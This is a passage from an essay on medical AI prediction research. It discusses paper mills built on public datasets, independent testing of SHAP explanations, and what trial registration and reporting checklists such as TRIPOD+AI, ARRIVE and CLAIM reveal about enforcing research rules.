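Rejected authors may also move to another dataset. Maupin and colleagues suggest that restrictions on other datasets may help explain the rapid growth in CDC WONDER papers, from 88 in 2021 to 1,223 in 2025, but their data do not establish this. Most of the growth in NHANES papers came from authors in China, whereas authors in Pakistan and India dominate the CDC WONDER papers, alongside a few from US or British institutions. If the same people had changed datasets, the affiliations in the two sets of papers should be more alike. Maupin and colleagues also discuss demand for publications among junior doctors, which could have produced the growth in CDC WONDER papers without any restrictions on NHANES.

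Rejecting formulaic papers early would remove only some untested explanations, because a careful team with its own hospital's data can also publish a SHAP chart that it never tested.

### Credit and money for evaluation

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose crediting evaluation as a contribution, an idea that has a precedent in prediction research. Moons and colleagues compare a prediction model to a drug or device, which a manufacturer develops once but others can evaluate many times. TRIPOD+AI covers papers that only evaluate an existing model. Journals could likewise publish papers in which an independent team tests existing explanations, such as SHAP charts or heatmaps.

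Independent teams would have less reason than a model's developers to hope that an explanation chart passes a test, but they would need access to the model, which many papers do not provide. TRIPOD+AI asks authors to give enough detail for outsiders to run the model, or to explain any restrictions, so enforcing that item would make independent tests much easier. Collins and colleagues suggest in the TRIPOD+AI paper that universities require doctoral students to follow the guideline in their theses. A department could also accept a rigorous test of an existing explanation as a thesis chapter, even if the student had not built a new model.

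Funders could pay for clinicians' time. The sepsis study would cost $8,640 in nurses' pay, so testing the charts in 100 similar papers would cost $864,000. Most of those models will never reach a hospital, and if five do, testing only their charts would cost $43,200. A funder could wait to fund a user study until a model had passed external validation and a hospital had agreed to consider it. The cheaper computer tests could come much earlier.

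Collins and colleagues also encourage funders to require applications for prediction research to include a plan for following TRIPOD+AI. A funder could add a question about who will use the explanation and how the team will test it. At that stage, applicants have not yet built the model and can still request money for the test. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether such a question would lead to more tests.

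### Whether a new rule would become another formality

Researchers who now add a chart because others expect one might add a test for the same reason. They could choose an easy test, report it in one sentence and learn nothing from it. Experience with other research rules suggests that this risk is real but depends on enforcement.

Journals can change research practice by refusing papers, as they did with trial registration. In 2005, a group of leading medical journals began to refuse papers on trials that had not been registered in advance. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, reported that the number of trials registered on the site rose by 73% in those months, from 13,153 to 22,714.

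But researchers don't always stick to what they registered. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues, 2009) examined 323 published trials. Researchers had registered only 147 of them before the trial ended and with a clear main outcome. In 46 of those 147 (31%), the main outcome in the paper differed from the registered one. Registration at least made it possible to count these changes.

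Registration may also have changed what trials find. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied large US-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After 2000, when registration had become standard for these trials, only 2 of 25 did. We would expect such a drop if researchers could no longer pick a favourable outcome after seeing the results. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and new treatments may have had more trouble improving on care that was already good.

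Reporting checklists have a weaker record. Hair, Macleod and colleagues randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal research at the journal *PLOS ONE* to the usual process or to a request for a completed checklist based on the ARRIVE guidelines (*A Randomised Controlled Trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE Guidelines*, 2019). No manuscript in either group complied fully. Full compliance is a demanding standard, but the experiment is strong evidence that asking authors to complete a checklist is not enough.

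Studies of CLAIM suggest the same, although they did not test a policy. *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* examined 138 papers on brain tumours from 2018 to 2021, which reported an average of 20 of CLAIM's 42 items. The checklist appeared only in 2020, so it was not available for the earlier papers. In a later review, *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, studies of infections around dental implants scored 73.3% on average. The higher score may reflect better reporting, but the reviews covered different topics, so they cannot establish a trend.

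The dental review also shows that an overall score can hide specific omissions. Only one of its studies reported an explainability method, and none was registered or had an accessible protocol. The scores were out of 40 items, so leaving out any one item lowered a study's score by only 2.5 percentage points. If a journal accepted papers that scored at least 70%, authors could leave out the item on explanations every time and still meet the threshold. The corneal disease review notes more generally that papers can name a relevant guideline without following it.

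A rule about explanations would need to be short and easy for someone other than the author to check. If authors present an explanation as useful to clinicians, a journal could require them to report the test they used, the pass mark and the date they set it, and the result. An editor could check the date against a registry. For tests that need no participants, the journal could rerun the authors' code for a random 5% of accepted papers. A journal that published 200 such papers a year would rerun ten, which is manageable if the authors can share their data or run the code while an editor watches.

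Journals should require tests only for explanations that authors choose to include. If journals also made explanations compulsory, researchers with good models would have to produce charts that nobody needed. Keeping explanations optional gives authors a fair choice between testing a chart and leaving it out. Some would leave it out, but readers would lose little if the authors would have included it only because they thought reviewers wanted it.

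If a rule required a formal test for every mention of SHAP, researchers who use it to find errors during development might stop mentioning it. Readers would then learn even less about the errors that explanations helped correct. Journals could avoid this by exempting charts that authors describe only as a tool for finding errors, and by asking the authors which errors they found.
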